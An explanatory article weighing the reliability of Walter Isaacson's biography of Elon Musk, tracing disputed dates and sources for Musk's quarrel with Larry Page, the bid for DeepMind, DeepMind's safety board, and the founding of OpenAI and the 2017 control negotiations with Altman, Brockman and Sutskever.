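# Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk" and the disputed story of Musk's breaks with Larry Page and OpenAI

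## What is the book, and how far did reviewers trust its reporting?

*Elon Musk* is Walter Isaacson's authorised biography of Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and bought the social network Twitter (now X) in 2022. Simon & Schuster published the 688-page book on September 12, 2023, and it debuted at number one on the New York Times nonfiction list. Most of it is about cars, rockets, Twitter and Musk's family. A smaller part covers how Musk came to fear artificial intelligence, fell out with a close friend over it and helped to start OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Other people remember several of these episodes differently, and some of the episodes came up when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

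Isaacson is a professor of history at Tulane University, a former editor of TIME and a former head of CNN. His earlier subjects include Steve Jobs, Albert Einstein and Benjamin Franklin. Three other men matter to the AI chapters. Larry Page co-founded Google and was for years a close friend of Musk, who often stayed at his house. Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer, co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Musk and others in late 2015 and came to run it.

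### How Isaacson made the book

Isaacson described his terms a week after publication, in the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Signature Event Walter Isaacson* (2023). Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's, had put the two in touch by phone. Isaacson asked to spend one week of every month with Musk for two years, with access to every meeting. He also said that Musk would have no control over the book and would not see it before publication. Musk said "OK" and announced the project on Twitter before Isaacson had told his publisher. Isaacson said that Musk kept his word and that he was kept out only of classified discussions, such as those with General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer.

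Simon & Schuster's description of the book, which Snopes (2023) reprinted, also mentions hours of interviews with Musk's family, friends, coworkers and adversaries. Isaacson told the Financial Times that Musk "never told me not to put anything in the book". That may well be true, but Musk's permission seems to have mattered for at least one of the main AI scenes. In March 2023 Musk called Isaacson to Austin, had him leave his phone indoors, and talked by a swimming pool about starting an AI company. Isaacson writes that Musk "later agreed" to let him use what he had said about AI.

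Isaacson began shadowing Musk in 2021, so he was able to watch Musk buy Twitter and plan his AI company, xAI. For what happened between Musk, Page, Hassabis and Altman from 2012 to 2018, he depended on what people told him and the documents they chose to share.

### The AI story, and who vouches for it

TIME published Isaacson's condensed version, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), six days before the book came out. It begins in 2012, when Musk met Hassabis at a conference. Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity, and Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it. He took his worries to Page, who dismissed them, and at Musk's 2013 birthday party Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours their own species. At the end of that year Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind and tried unsuccessfully to stop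 the sale. Page agreed to an outside safety board, which met once and which Musk thought worthless. Musk then turned to Altman, and they founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In 2018 Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, but the team refused and Musk broke with them. Altman then set up a for-profit arm that took a large investment from Microsoft. Musk summoned Altman in February 2023 to justify the change, attacked OpenAI in public and founded xAI.

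The story is very tidy, with each step leading to the next. Some parts of it rest more on Musk's word than others.

| Episode, with Isaacson's date | Whom he quotes | What he tells without naming a source |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis warns Musk, 2012 | Hassabis, on liking Musk and visiting SpaceX | The warning, and Musk's near-minute of silence |
| The argument with Page, 2013 | Musk's retort, and one word of Page's | Page's reasoning |
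| The attempt to stop the DeepMind sale, end of 2013 | Musk, speaking to Hassabis on Skype | The effort to raise money |
| The safety board's meeting | Nobody | Musk's verdict on it |
| Musk's meeting with President Obama, May 2015 | Musk | The advice Musk gave |
| The founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Musk, on wanting a "Linux version of AI" | The discussion at the founding dinner |
| The break with OpenAI, 2018 | Nobody | All of it |
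| Musk confronts Altman, February 2023 | Altman, on Musk's character, to the journalist Kara Swisher | What each man argued in the room |
| Musk plans xAI, March 2023 | Musk, speaking to Isaacson | Little, since Isaacson was there |

Musk is the main voice in five of the nine. Hassabis vouches for the friendly beginning and Altman for Musk's sincerity, but neither is quoted on any point where he and Musk might disagree. Isaacson only paraphrases Altman's defence of the for-profit arm. He describes Page's philosophy of machine consciousness in some detail but quotes nothing that Page told him.

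Isaacson may still have had a second witness despite these gaps, because a magazine extract leaves out attributions that a book's chapters and notes can include, and other people were present for several of these scenes. Luke Nosek, a friend of Musk's, joined the Skype call, and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the safety board's meeting. But readers of the extract, which is where many people will have come across the story, cannot tell Musk's recollection from anyone else's.

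### What the reviewers trusted

Many reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and called it a "warts-and-all portrait" of a man with a great many faults. The reviewer for Quartz thought Isaacson portrayed Musk well as a visionary with violent mood swings, but didn't find the portrait surprising. Constance Grady, in Vox, called the reporting "rigorous and dogged" but complained that Isaacson asked all the wrong questions. Andrew Hill, a journalist discussing the year's business books for Five Books, described it as an account of being with Musk by a writer who does not step back to say what it all means.

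This praise is mostly for Isaacson having been there, seen a great deal, and printed things that embarrass Musk. The doubts concern how he handled claims about events he could not have witnessed. In *Elon Musk Wants to Save Humanity. The Only Problem* (2023), Jennifer Szalai of the New York Times noted Isaacson's scores of interviews and his access to private emails and texts. She called him a patient chronicler of obsession who, with Musk, "can occasionally seem too patient".

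Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, objected to the "great man" biography as a form, arguing that it takes the subject's greatness as given and trades unflattering anecdotes for access. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Is 'Too Close to His Subject,' Reviewers Say* quoted his harshest line, that this is "the book Musk would have written himself". Merchant went through Isaacson's list of interviewees and found executives, venture capitalists, founders and senior engineers, but no line workers, nobody who had tried to unionise a Tesla plant and no relatives of people who died in crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. His criticism seems fair for the Tesla chapters. It has less force against the AI chapters, because founders and executives were directly involved in those events. There, it matters more whether Isaacson checked their accounts against one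 another.

Of the reviewers, Elizabeth Lopatto checked the book's text against its source notes most closely, in The Verge's *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson* (2023). Isaacson's opening pages, for instance, describe a wilderness camp that Musk attended as a boy, where a child supposedly died every few years. Lopatto found no schoolmate among the interviewees and no news report supporting the claim, so the likely source was the Musk family. She concluded that both Musk and Isaacson are unreliable narrators.

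None of this scepticism extended to Isaacson's account of Page, DeepMind or the founding of OpenAI. In her few sentences on AI, Lopatto accused Isaacson of accepting Musk's hype about AI and Tesla's humanoid robot "wholesale". She was objecting to his treatment of Musk's forecasts and did not dispute the history. The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest ideas and pettiest rages in Walter Isaacson's Elon Musk biography* repeated Isaacson's account of the argument with Page, including its date, without testing it. It did observe that Isaacson "rarely" scrutinises Musk's positions on AI and Mars himself and leaves that to rival tycoons.

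Interviewers didn't probe the story either. Todd Bishop of GeekWire remarked to Isaacson that, going by the book, Page had inadvertently set off the events that led to ChatGPT. Isaacson recounted those events again without expressing any doubts. He was also imprecise about details when he spoke. In the TIME extract, Tesla's cars send back 160 billion frames of video a day, but he said eight billion a day at the Economic Club and eight million a week to GeekWire. The AI chapters depend on similarly small facts, such as the year a party took place, though people do misspeak on stage and the video figures don't affect the account of Page.

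### The Starlink correction

Outsiders tested only one passage, and it proved wrong before the book went on sale. Ukraine's forces had relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Isaacson wrote that Musk learned that September of a Ukrainian plan to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone submarines. Fearing a nuclear response, Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the coast. In Isaacson's account, the drones then lost their connection and washed ashore. CNN reported the passage on September 7, 2023, and the Washington Post published Isaacson's own adaptation of the chapter.

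Musk replied on X that Starlink had never been active in the area, so SpaceX had deactivated nothing. He said he had refused an emergency request to switch it on as far as Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* cites a New York Magazine report that he also texted Isaacson.

Isaacson revised his account twice, on dates that Fortune (2023) gives as the Friday and Saturday of that week. He first clarified that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had declined to enable it there. The next day he wrote that he had mistakenly thought, from his conversations with Musk, that Musk set the policy on the night of the attack, whereas Musk "now says" that it was already in place. Musk thanked him publicly. The Post corrected its excerpt, and Simon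 & Schuster told CNN's Oliver Darcy that it would correct later editions (*An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*).

The corrected versions do not quite match. The Post wrote that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began, while Musk said there had never been any coverage to disable. A few days later he gave a further reason at a conference, saying that US sanctions barred SpaceX from switching Starlink on in Crimea without government approval. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm this but had no answer by the time it published. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said that Starlink had not worked near Crimea for a time, and he doubted that Musk had pressed some button to stop the drones. His account is useful support from outside Musk's circle for the lack of coverage, but it does not establish when the gap began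 or who decided on it.

Isaacson has been fairly open about how he made the mistake. He told the Economic Club that Musk called him on a Friday night while Isaacson was at a high-school football game in New Orleans. Musk kept repeating that he was not going to allow the attack to use Starlink. "I made an interpretation," Isaacson told GeekWire, namely that Musk had shut the service off that night. So by his own recollection, Isaacson heard an ambiguous refusal but wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to shut off the service. He gave readers no hint that this was an inference.

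Lopatto looked up the sources for this passage too. The notes list interviews with Musk and two people who work for him, emails from Lauren Dreyer, news articles, and text messages from the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, "provided by Elon Musk". She could not find any mention of drone submarines washing ashore in the articles.

She objected at least as much to the correction as to the error. Isaacson had replaced one account from Musk with another from Musk, when he could have interviewed Ukrainian and American military sources. He had also stated what "the Ukrainians" believed, though the only Ukrainian evidence he listed was one minister's messages. And he had added that Musk was "probably" right to fear a major war. Around the time of publication, he told GeekWire that this fear was perhaps "too apocalyptic".

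Budanov's remarks suggest that the new version is closer to the truth, but Isaacson arrived at it by asking Musk again. Nick Heer, in *Walter Isaacson Calls Into Question the Accuracy of His Own Book* on his blog Pixel Envy, worried about the accuracy of the other 600-odd pages, given that Musk "is not a reliable narrator". The media critic Dan Kennedy, in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*, thought the affair did more harm to Isaacson than to Musk.

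Isaacson argues that the correction doesn't change the chapter's main point, that one businessman had the power to let an attack succeed or fail, and let it fail. This seems right, but it does little to reassure anyone who wants to use the book as evidence about AI. Hardly anyone disputes that Musk feared AI, argued with Page and helped to start OpenAI. The disputes are about when events happened and what caused them, and Isaacson got the timing wrong on Crimea even though Musk was taking his calls and reporters were covering the war daily.

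### The people he did not reach

Vivian Wilson, Musk's estranged eldest surviving child, told NBC News that the book's portrait of her was inaccurate and unfair, and that Isaacson never contacted her before printing it. The book calls her Jenna and presents her as a radical Marxist whose break with her father helped push his politics to the right. Isaacson's source for that description was Christiana Musk, who is married to Musk's brother Kimbal. Isaacson replied that he had tried to reach Wilson through family members, but she says nobody approached her.

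Both statements could be true if a relative failed to pass on a message, but going through relatives was a weak way to seek comment from someone who had gone to court to separate herself from that family. Isaacson told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that he had no agenda. Wilson later told Teen Vogue that he did have one, to make her father look good or at least more complex than he is. Whatever his motives, Isaacson's access produced vivid scenes but came through Musk and the people around him, and he only sometimes checked what they told him against outsiders. He is often an eyewitness to the events of 2023, but his accounts of the quarrel with Page and the founding of OpenAI rely on other people's memories, especially Musk's, and need checking against what the other participants have said or written.

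## When did Page call Musk a speciesist, and how does the date bear on the bid for DeepMind?

The people who have described Musk's argument with Page mostly agree on what each man believed, but their dates for it differ by two years. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a guest who heard Page's side, gives the fullest statement of it in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and don't try to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it would have to be digital to do so. His worries about AI were that paranoia would delay this future or bring about a military takeover of the technology.

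In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness would be any less valuable in a machine than in a human, if a machine could be conscious, and he thought Musk's attachment to human consciousness was sentimental. Page's argument is serious, because anyone who thinks that experience matters wherever it occurs will struggle to explain why it should matter less in silicon. Critics in animal ethics use the term "speciesist" for people who discount an animal's suffering merely because the animal isn't human, and Page was extending the charge to machines.

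Musk replied that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. He called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe that nobody should let go out. According to Tegmark, he also kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. That question is a serious one even for someone with no special loyalty to humans. Such a person could accept that a conscious machine would count for as much as a human and still doubt that the machines people build will be conscious or will leave anyone else alive.

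It isn't clear how Page would have answered. Over dinner that evening, he told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. This fits poorly with Isaacson's version, in which the value of machine minds seems to depend on their being conscious. No account from Page himself seems to be public, and Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) says that neither he nor Google immediately replied to a request for comment. Everything known about his argument comes from Musk or from guests at the party, where Tegmark thought Page seemed outnumbered.

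### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson puts the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article published three months after his book, puts it at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, also in Napa. The article draws on interviews with two of the guests. In its account, Musk's wife, Talulah Riley, threw a three-day party at a resort, and Musk and Page sat down by the pool after dinner on the first night. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Some of the other guests moved closer to listen, and Page finally called Musk a "specieist".

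Tegmark gives an exact date, July 18, 2015. He too remembers Napa, a pool, Musk and Riley as hosts, and a debate that went on past midnight before a growing group of onlookers. He published this in 2017, two years after the events, when there was no lawsuit over them. He isn't neutral on the substance of the debate, since Musk had pledged in January 2015 to fund a research programme on AI safety that Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was promoting, but that gives him no reason to change the date.

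The two accounts may not be fully independent. The Times doesn't name the two guests it cites, and one of them could be Tegmark, since the article shares his unusual spelling, "specieist". Even so, at least one eyewitness gives a precise date, while Isaacson wasn't there.

Isaacson's date also conflicts with another passage in his own book, which the blogger Philip Greenspun (2023) quotes in *Elon Musk provides inspiration for the damaged*. According to that passage, Riley rented a mock castle in Tarrytown, New York, for Musk's 42nd birthday in June 2013 and invited forty friends. At the party, Musk threw a 350-pound sumo wrestler and blew out a disc in his neck. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), also places the June 2013 party in a Tarrytown castle, and says that Page urged Hassabis there to join Google.

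The simplest explanation is that Isaacson gave the wrong year for the 2015 party. Napa, the birthday and the insult all match what Tegmark and the Times describe. But Musk could have celebrated twice in 2013, on opposite coasts, or Isaacson could have the year right and the place wrong, since Mallaby's account has Page in Tarrytown too.

The two men surely argued about this more than once. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" during late-night conversations at Page's house in Palo Alto. Ashlee Vance's earlier biography of Musk came out in May 2015, two months before the Napa party. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) notes that the biography already reported Musk's fear that Page might naively be building an evil AI. Musk later gave yet another version of the argument under oath, and one reporter understood him to say it took place at Page's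 home.

Musk's reply also varies between accounts. In Isaacson's book, he says that he is pro-human and likes humanity, with an expletive. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* also quotes him answering the label with "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me." Neither reply appears in Tegmark's account or the Times. So Musk may have combined several evenings into one when he talked to Isaacson, which is easy to do after years of the same argument with the same friend.

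### Why two years matter

Google announced that it was buying DeepMind in January 2014. If Page called Musk a speciesist in June 2013, the insult could have prompted Musk's attempt to stop the sale at the end of that year. Isaacson makes this connection when he writes, straight after the party scene, that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear of Google's plans. If the argument took place in July 2015, it came eighteen months after the sale was announced and about five months before OpenAI launched, so it could have helped bring about OpenAI but could not have prompted the bid.

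Musk may still have distrusted Page in 2013. The conversations in Palo Alto could have been enough to alarm him, and he reportedly spoke to Hassabis about Page during the bid. But of these events, only the party had dozens of witnesses. With the party moved to 2015, the evidence that Musk tried to buy DeepMind because of Page's views on human extinction is mostly Musk's own account.

Page doesn't seem to have noticed a rupture. At a TED event in March 2014, two months after the sale, he told Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Thier quotes his explanation that Musk wants to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". This is one of the few relevant things Page has said himself, and it makes him sound less indifferent to human survival than other people's accounts do. But it was a friendly remark on a stage, and he may have been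 more candid in the conversation by the pool.

### The bid for DeepMind

Hassabis reached Musk through the investor Peter Thiel, who had put £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) into DeepMind at the start with his venture capital firm. Hassabis and Musk met at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, then had lunch in the SpaceX canteen. The two published accounts of the lunch are similar. In Isaacson's, Musk described Mars as a refuge from war, asteroids or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of dangers. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Hassabis replied that the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Both accounts say Musk was lost for words. Soon afterwards he invested $5 million in DeepMind, breaking his informal rule against putting money into companies he didn't run.

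Isaacson mentions briefly that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the lunch. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post assessing Mallaby's history, Musk bragged to Page about his investment and so possibly prompted Google to buy the company. If so, Musk helped set off the sale that he later tried to stop.

Google's interest in DeepMind also began well before Isaacson says Musk heard of it. Three people told the Times that Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. In Mallaby's account, Page was courting Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in Tarrytown, about six months before Isaacson says Musk found out.

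At the end of 2013, Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to put together the money for a rival offer for DeepMind. At a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and spent an hour talking to Hassabis on Skype. Musk argued that Page was the wrong person to control the future of AI. That remark rests on Isaacson's interviews, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported the bid in May 2023, in an article that Kanebridge News reprinted as *Elon Musk Tries to Direct AI—Again*. The article presented Musk as a man whom rivals and former allies had outmanoeuvred for a decade. Mallaby dates the bid to early 2014, but the effort probably ran over the new year, which would make the difference from Isaacson trivial.

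It is less clear how far the bid got. The news site ForkLog, summarising the Journal's report, wrote that Musk made a "last-minute" offer and that Google outbid him. But Business Insider reported that the offer never reached DeepMind's board. If that is right, the directors never had two offers to compare, and "outbid" overstates how far Musk got. He seems to have been pleading with Hassabis not to sell while he and Nosek looked for the money. None of these accounts gives the amount the two men raised.

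Hassabis had several reasons to prefer Google:

- **He needed money.** By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further, finding DeepMind too expensive and, more oddly, too mainstream. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising.
- **Talent had become very expensive.** Around then Google paid $44 million to hire the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after an auction from which DeepMind quickly dropped out. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he concluded that it couldn't compete alone.
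- **Google accepted his conditions.** He and his co-founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes, and that an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these terms. Hassabis also thought that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, failed to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.
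- **Google had the computers.** *Book review* gives this as the main reason. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, whereas Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful without Thiel.

These reasons explain why Hassabis chose Google better than why he turned Musk down. The LessWrong reviewer says that Mallaby writes little about the refusal of Musk, and that other sources conflict on which buyer would have given DeepMind more autonomy. The reviewer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Hassabis couldn't have known that in 2013, when Tesla had not yet had a profitable year.

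Published prices for the sale differ, but the difference doesn't affect the dispute between Musk and Page. Business Insider and Thier give $500 million, while the Times says Google offered $650 million.

Mallaby takes a darker view of Musk's motives than Isaacson does. In a passage reproduced in *Book review*, he writes that Musk tried to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and was still bitter a year later. Mallaby thinks Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself. Musk took to calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for his book, so his account may reflect DeepMind's side. But it usefully corrects Isaacson's extract, where Musk distrusts only Page, and Hassabis appears only as a man Musk liked and tried to rescue. Musk may well have both feared for humanity and resented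 losing.

### The DeepMind safety board

Isaacson also gets the order of events after the sale wrong. He writes that Page "initially agreed" to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. The council met only once, with Page, Hassabis, Hoffman and Google's chairman Eric Schmidt among those present, and Musk was unimpressed. "So", Isaacson continues, Musk began hosting dinners about how to counter Google and make AI safer, and even met President Obama in May 2015.

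But the board first met on August 14, 2015, according to Metz and colleagues. They cite three people familiar with the meeting for its setting, a conference room just outside Musk's office. This was three months after the date Isaacson gives for the meeting with Obama, which was itself disputed in court. Musk can't have gone to the president out of disappointment with a board that had yet to meet. He might have been impatient with Google for taking so long to convene it, but Isaacson doesn't say that.

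Musk was already working on AI safety in other ways. Tegmark writes that Musk went to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, seven months before the board met, and pledged money there for safety research. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had helped to organise the conference and also attended. The two men were therefore still going to the same safety meetings in early 2015, which is hard to reconcile with a story in which Google's bad faith had already driven Musk to act alone.

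Isaacson is also vague about whose idea the board was. A reader of his extract could easily think Page conceded it to Musk after the failed bid. The Times reports that DeepMind's founders demanded it as a condition of the sale. Mallaby's history agrees, and says Mustafa Suleyman, one of Hassabis's two co-founders, was the keenest to press Google for it. Isaacson's sentence isn't false, since Page could have "agreed" to what the founders asked. But he leaves out that the founders had made safety a term of the deal, which makes Musk look like the only person who was worried.

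The two sides also remember the meeting differently. Musk thought the board was a sham. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had come to SpaceX as invited guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. The planning for OpenAI overlapped with the board's only meeting. His complaint suggests a second reason the board never met again, since DeepMind was unlikely to want to keep briefing people who were setting up a competitor. Both men could be right, because a board can be powerless and its members can also have a conflict of interest.

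### What ended the friendship

Isaacson has given two explanations for the end of Musk's friendship with Page. In a podcast, he said their argument over AI ended it. For the book, Musk told him the cause was OpenAI's hiring of Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who joined in 2015 as a co-founder and chief scientist.

Sutskever was one of the two students who came to Google with Hinton in the $44 million deal. Thier reports that OpenAI offered him a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. Hassabis fought to keep him at Google. In remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted that November, Musk recalled Sutskever going "back and forth" between him and Hassabis in one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. He called the hire the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Musk told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and "refused to hang out with me anymore". Musk says he told Page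 that a countervailing force wouldn't have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about safety.

Isaacson's podcast explanation doesn't fit his own date. If the argument happened in 2013, it didn't end the friendship, because Page praised Musk in public in 2014 and came to his party in July 2015. The argument could have ended the friendship only if it happened in 2015, as the Times and Tegmark say. In that case, the argument and the hiring were within about five months of each other, and their effects are hard to separate. The Times reports that the two men stopped speaking "soon after the party", and that Musk later called the insult "the last straw". According to Fox Business's summary of the book, they barely spoke again after OpenAI launched. They both attended the safety board's meeting in August, but that shows only that they were still willing to be at the same meeting.

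The explanations also differ on who ended the friendship. Musk did if the cause was Page's insult, and Page did if it was Musk's hiring of Sutskever. The second seems more likely, because it is Musk's own account and it flatters him less than a break over the survival of humanity would. It gives Page the ordinary grievance that a friend hired away one of his best scientists. The guests at Napa don't seem to have thought they were watching a friendship end, either. According to the Times, many of them were startled but amused, and thought it was another of the esoteric debates that often break out at Silicon Valley parties.

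## Why was OpenAI founded, and why did Musk break with Altman?

In Isaacson's account, Musk helped to start OpenAI after failing to get Page or President Obama to act. Musk said Obama "got it" but wasn't going to do anything about it. Musk then turned to Sam Altman, and at a small dinner in Palo Alto the two decided to found a nonprofit laboratory that would counter Google and make its software open source. They also discussed whether a few AI systems under corporate control would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many would be safer because competing systems could keep one another in check.

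### Who proposed the laboratory

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit, begins with a proposal from Altman to Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". On June 24, Altman sent a fuller plan for a team of seven to ten people, with five overseers including Musk, Bill Gates and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

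If the party in Napa was in July 2015, Musk had already accepted the mission, the nonprofit and a seat on its board by then, so his argument with Page there can't have given anyone the idea for OpenAI. Metz and colleagues place the dinner with Altman at the Rosewood hotel a few weeks after the party, when the two men had been planning for about two months.

Musk may still have started the conversation. He and Altman may have talked before the first email in the lawsuit, and Altman's June message mentions a letter on AI regulation that they had evidently already discussed. Perhaps Musk spread the alarm and Altman turned it into a proposal.

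The argument with Page may also have made Musk more committed. In June, Altman was asking him only for a monthly visit, or at least some public support. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes trial exhibits in which, by November, Musk was suggesting names for the laboratory, offering it data from Tesla's cars, and promising whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. The party and the only meeting of the DeepMind safety board both fell between those dates. But Musk was also very impressed by the people Altman had recruited, which could explain his enthusiasm just as well.

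Isaacson makes the founders sound more committed to openness than they were. Altman's June plan did not settle which work to publish, and in November he proposed requiring board approval to release anything that might endanger humanity. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. His agreement weakens his later complaint that OpenAI had become closed source, although such a quick, one-word reply is little evidence of careful thought.

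Both sides can also quote Musk on the nonprofit structure. On November 20, 2015, he told Altman it would probably be better to have a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI (2024) puts this near the top of a timeline titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. But in another email that month, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity), which would keep any surplus as reserves. The founders chose the charity and declared in the articles of incorporation they filed in December that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk's case that Altman broke a promise starts from this document.

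### The talks of 2017

Isaacson explains Musk's 2018 break with OpenAI in three sentences. He attributes it to Musk's determination to develop AI at his own companies, and says Altman stepped in as president after the team refused to join Tesla. The full book, as quoted in one reader's published Kindle highlights, adds that Musk thought OpenAI was falling behind Google. Neither version mentions that the founders had spent the autumn of 2017 negotiating over who would own and control a for-profit OpenAI, though Isaacson may discuss those talks elsewhere in the book.

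The founders started talking about a for-profit because they needed more computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that reaching AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk had already written to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in December 2016 that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". On August 11, 2017, an OpenAI system beat top human players in one-on-one games of Dota 2, a video game, and Musk told the others that this was the "triggering event" for the next step.

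TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman, a co-founder and now president of OpenAI, testified that the others first proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for those who put in cash. Altman recalled that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity. DW reported that Altman told the jury the number had "softened" but "always was a majority". By September, Brockman and Sutskever had drawn up a table giving Musk 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. OpenAI acknowledges that they came close to accepting his terms.

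They disagreed most about control. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk having control for two or three years. He found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. On September 13, he proposed that he would appoint four directors and each of the other three founders would appoint one. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

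Both sides have quoted Musk selectively to suit their case. OpenAI's timeline introduces that email with the words about initial control and leaves out "but this will change quickly", though it prints the full text underneath. Musk's lawyers quoted him, from notes of a call that September, as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the longer passage, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that would be philanthropic in spirit. On September 15, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered that company as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

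This registration is the strongest evidence for OpenAI, because Musk can't easily argue that he opposed a for-profit OpenAI on principle when he had one set up. He testified that he objects only to turning a charity into a business. But according to the call notes, he discussed such a change, while saying the nonprofit should continue "in some form".

Altman's best-known testimony is weaker evidence. The co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman remembered him replying that he hadn't thought about it a ton, but maybe he should pass it to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* shortened this to Musk wanting his children to have control, omitting the "maybe". The answer was offhand, and an opponent recalled it more than eight years later, so it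 is hardly evidence of a plan. Altman also said Musk promised to give up control over time but refused to sign a contract saying so, and that claim matters more.

Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive, as Fortune (2026) notes, and Altman's co-founders didn't fully trust him either.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Brockman and Sutskever set out their doubts about both men on September 20, 2017, in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They pointed out that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship by someone like Hassabis, so it made no sense to create one for Musk. They asked Altman why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him, and whether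 AGI was really his main motivation.

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. According to The Ringer, Altman answered the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

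Musk has a reasonable complaint about this exchange. He testified that the others had gone back on what they had agreed, and their email partly supports him, because they wrote that they had realised their "mistake" while considering their final commitment. He then gave them a clear choice, and Altman chose the nonprofit. Yet by November 6, according to Brockman's notes, Altman was telling his two colleagues that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". A b-corp here is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

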